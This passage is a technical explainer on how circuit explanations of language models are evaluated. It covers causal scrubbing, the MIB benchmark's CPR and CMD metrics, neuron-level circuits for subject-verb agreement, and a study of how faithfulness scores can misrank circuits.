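If the S-Inhibition heads carried only the position of the repeated name, swapping their activations between any two prompts with the repeated name in the same position would make no difference. When Wang and colleagues made such a swap, using sentences with new names in the same arrangement, 2.45 of the original 3.55 logits remained, so the swap preserved about 69% of the behaviour. The heads must also carry something else, perhaps the name itself.

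Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that a hypothesis permits, at the same time:

1. Draw a reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that supposedly matters there, draw another input that has the same value of the feature the component supposedly represents.
3. Treat the new input as the reference for that component, and repeat the procedure for everything that feeds into it.
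4. Wherever the hypothesis calls a connection unimportant, use the activation from a completely random input.
5. Average the loss over many such runs and compare it with the intact model's loss.

Redwood Research insists on resampling because the claim being tested is that an activation carries no relevant information about the particular input. Even if that is true, the model may still rely on the activation having its usual range of values, and replacing it with zero or its mean would change that range.

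Researchers tested their own explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Part of the explanation is that two heads check whether the string begins with an open parenthesis and has as many closing parentheses as open ones, and that a third checks whether a parenthesis ever closes before it opens. Adding an account of how the first two heads do this preserved 88% of the model's performance. Adding an account of the third head instead preserved 84%, and adding both preserved 72%. The test of the complete hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

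They also tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This account preserved only 35% of performance. The figure rose to 86% after they allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens and to receive information through several additional routes.

These percentages also depend on a baseline. For the parentheses model, 0% is the loss when the model's answers are paired with randomly shuffled labels. A confident model has a very high loss under shuffling, much higher than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50% probability to each of two equally common classes. The intact model's loss is almost zero, so if the shuffled loss were above about 2.5, a score of 72% would mean a loss worse than guessing 50% every time.

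Causal scrubbing has other limits. It swaps activations only between inputs with exactly the same value of a feature, which is awkward for continuous quantities, and the dataset may contain no second input with the right value. If two features always occur together, the test can't determine which of them a component represents. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

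Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. If an explanation of indirect object identification (IOI) omits the Negative Name Mover heads, which push the model away from the correct answer, scrubbing removes their effect and improves the score. That improvement can offset the loss from a real gap elsewhere in the explanation. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would change the score most.

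One author later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the percentages. He still considered the metric the most reasonable available, but he had come to doubt that anyone could explain realistic models faithfully. The team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores. That seems a fair use of the test, which is better at exposing gaps in an explanation than at showing how much they matter.

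Later work supports the view that causal scrubbing is demanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easier to understand. The circuits passed a mean-ablation test but were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and even one of its conditions was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. Activation patching easily gave good scores, but for circuits that the researchers found unsatisfying, presumably because patching from a matched prompt leaves so much of the computation in place.

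### A benchmark with fixed counterfactuals

A benchmark can make scores comparable by fixing these choices for everyone. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this for IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt's fixed counterfactual partner supplies the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues agree with Miller and colleagues that the partner largely defines the task. For example, if the partner replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name.

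They also separate two aims that researchers had combined under "faithfulness". One is to find the parts that help the model do a task, and the other is to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes. Each discovery method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

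CPR = ∫ f(k) dk,

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards high performance even above 100%. CMD, the circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is the best score. A method whose circuits scored 80% over half the range and 120% over the other half would have a CPR of 1, but its CMD would be 0.2.

A method gets a CMD of about 0.75 if its circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to half the edges. Those sizes contribute 0.5, and the calculation adds 0.25 by drawing a straight line from 0 at half the edges to 1 at the whole model. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so they recovered almost nothing until they included the whole model.

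CMD depends very little on how faithful small circuits are. A method that failed completely up to 1% of the edges and was perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of only 0.014. Circuits small enough for a person to study often have 1% of the edges or fewer.

The table compares versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. All CMD scores use counterfactual ablation for the final test, whatever ablation the search used. The last column gives the AUROC for telling a known IOI circuit's edges from the others, in a model built to contain that circuit. Higher AUROC is better.

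| Ablation used in the search | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Searching with counterfactual ablation usually gives the best CMD, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the search then resembles the test. On the known circuit, however, searching with mean or optimal ablation gave a slightly better AUROC. That result comes from only one constructed model, but it suggests that the lead in CMD may partly reflect the match between the search and test ablations. The benchmark can show which method best finds circuits for its own test, but not whether the same method would do best on another test.

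### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues applied the faithfulness and completeness formulas to much finer units. They asked which MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They mean-ablated everything in the graph outside the circuit and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms.

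With RelP, the modified gradient method that Li and Subramani also used, about 200 neurons (counted separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the entries of MLP outputs, and about the same size as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

Neurons and block outputs can be compared fairly with respect to the baseline, because m(∅) is the same for both. A block's output is a linear function of its neurons, so setting every neuron to its mean also sets every output to its mean. The baseline can differ for the residual stream and the attention outputs, which Arora and colleagues also tested. Ablating all of either one removes different parts of the model than ablating all the neurons does, so the same percentage may represent a different number of logits.

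The nodes of this graph are MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running in both the circuit test and the baseline. The faithfulness score is the share of the MLP neurons' contribution that the 200 chosen neurons preserve. Even a nearly perfect score therefore doesn't mean that those neurons can produce the right verb on their own.

When Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without paired sentences, using both mean and zero ablation, neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. On the MIB tasks for Llama 3.1, where the components are heads and MLP blocks, RelP and the ordinary counterfactual version of EAP both had an average CMD of 0.08. Specifying the connections was harder than choosing the neurons. Keeping about 100,000 edges between neurons preserved just over 80% of the behaviour.

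### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A high score is most useful if it helps researchers choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does on 14 tasks. Four had published circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, naming a later year, Docstring and completing acronyms. The other ten used small models built to contain known circuits.

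The experiment used four discovery methods with 30 random seeds on each task, which gave 1,680 circuits, each the same size as the published or known circuit for its task. The faithfulness score was the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. The agreement score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. (For later years, it was based on correct answers instead.) The agreement score always used resampling ablation, while the faithfulness score used resampling, mean or zero ablation. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score has the lower agreement score.

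The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks in pretrained models, counting only pairs in which both circuits come from the same method. The figures in brackets are the average loss of agreement, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit that scores as more faithful in a misranked pair.

| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
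| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC (removes edges one at a time) | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP (learns a mask over edges) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would misrank at most half of the pairs, so faithfulness under zero ablation was often little better than chance at predicting agreement. In the constructed models, the overall misranking rates were lower, at 8.7% for resample ablation, 12.0% for mean ablation and 28.9% for zero ablation.

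Misranking also occurred without the search methods, when Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping some of the edges or heads in the published and known circuits for others. On the task of naming a later year, the misranking rate for these circuits rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness was worse by 25.5 points on average.

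Some of these reversals may not be mistakes, however. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1 on each of ten prompts. Circuit A gives 0.6 and 0.4 on every prompt. Circuit B matches the model exactly on nine prompts but gives 0.4 and 0.6 on the tenth. A has the same top answer as the model on all ten prompts and B on only nine, so A is better by that measure. But the average KL divergence from the model is 0.23 for A and 0.06 for B, so many researchers would reasonably call B more faithful.

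Geng and colleagues found that in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the pretrained models, the circuit with lower agreement scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. Its agreement was at least 5 points lower in only 144 of those cases. The fact that the three measures give the same ranking doesn't remove the difficulty, because circuit B would also score better on all of them. Unlike agreement, all three take account of how strongly the circuit favours an answer.

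The agreement score's use of resampling also matters. When faithfulness uses zeros, a reversal may show only that zeros and resampled values favour different circuits, as expected from Miller and colleagues' results. The resampling column is a fairer comparison, but its average losses are at most 2 points. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, that is at most six answers out of 300.

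Geng and colleagues' best evidence that the replacement values cause some of the reversals comes from a repair experiment. They chose 100 misranked pairs in which the reversal held on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least 0.5 points. Without changing either circuit, they restored the intact model's activations on some connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections for each pair and counted a repair only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

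This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which faithfulness was measured with resampling. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, usually a single group leading into one component. So replacing the input to one component can change which of two circuits looks more faithful, even when the replacement is a natural activation from another prompt.

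With so many attempts per pair, some repairs could be due to chance, particularly where the two circuits were nearly tied. Restored activations may also carry information that the circuits could not compute, which is why Geng and colleagues don't offer the repaired score as a new measure of faithfulness. A useful control would apply the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs. If those rankings reversed just as often, the repairs would show that the rankings are fragile, but not that the intact activations make them more accurate.
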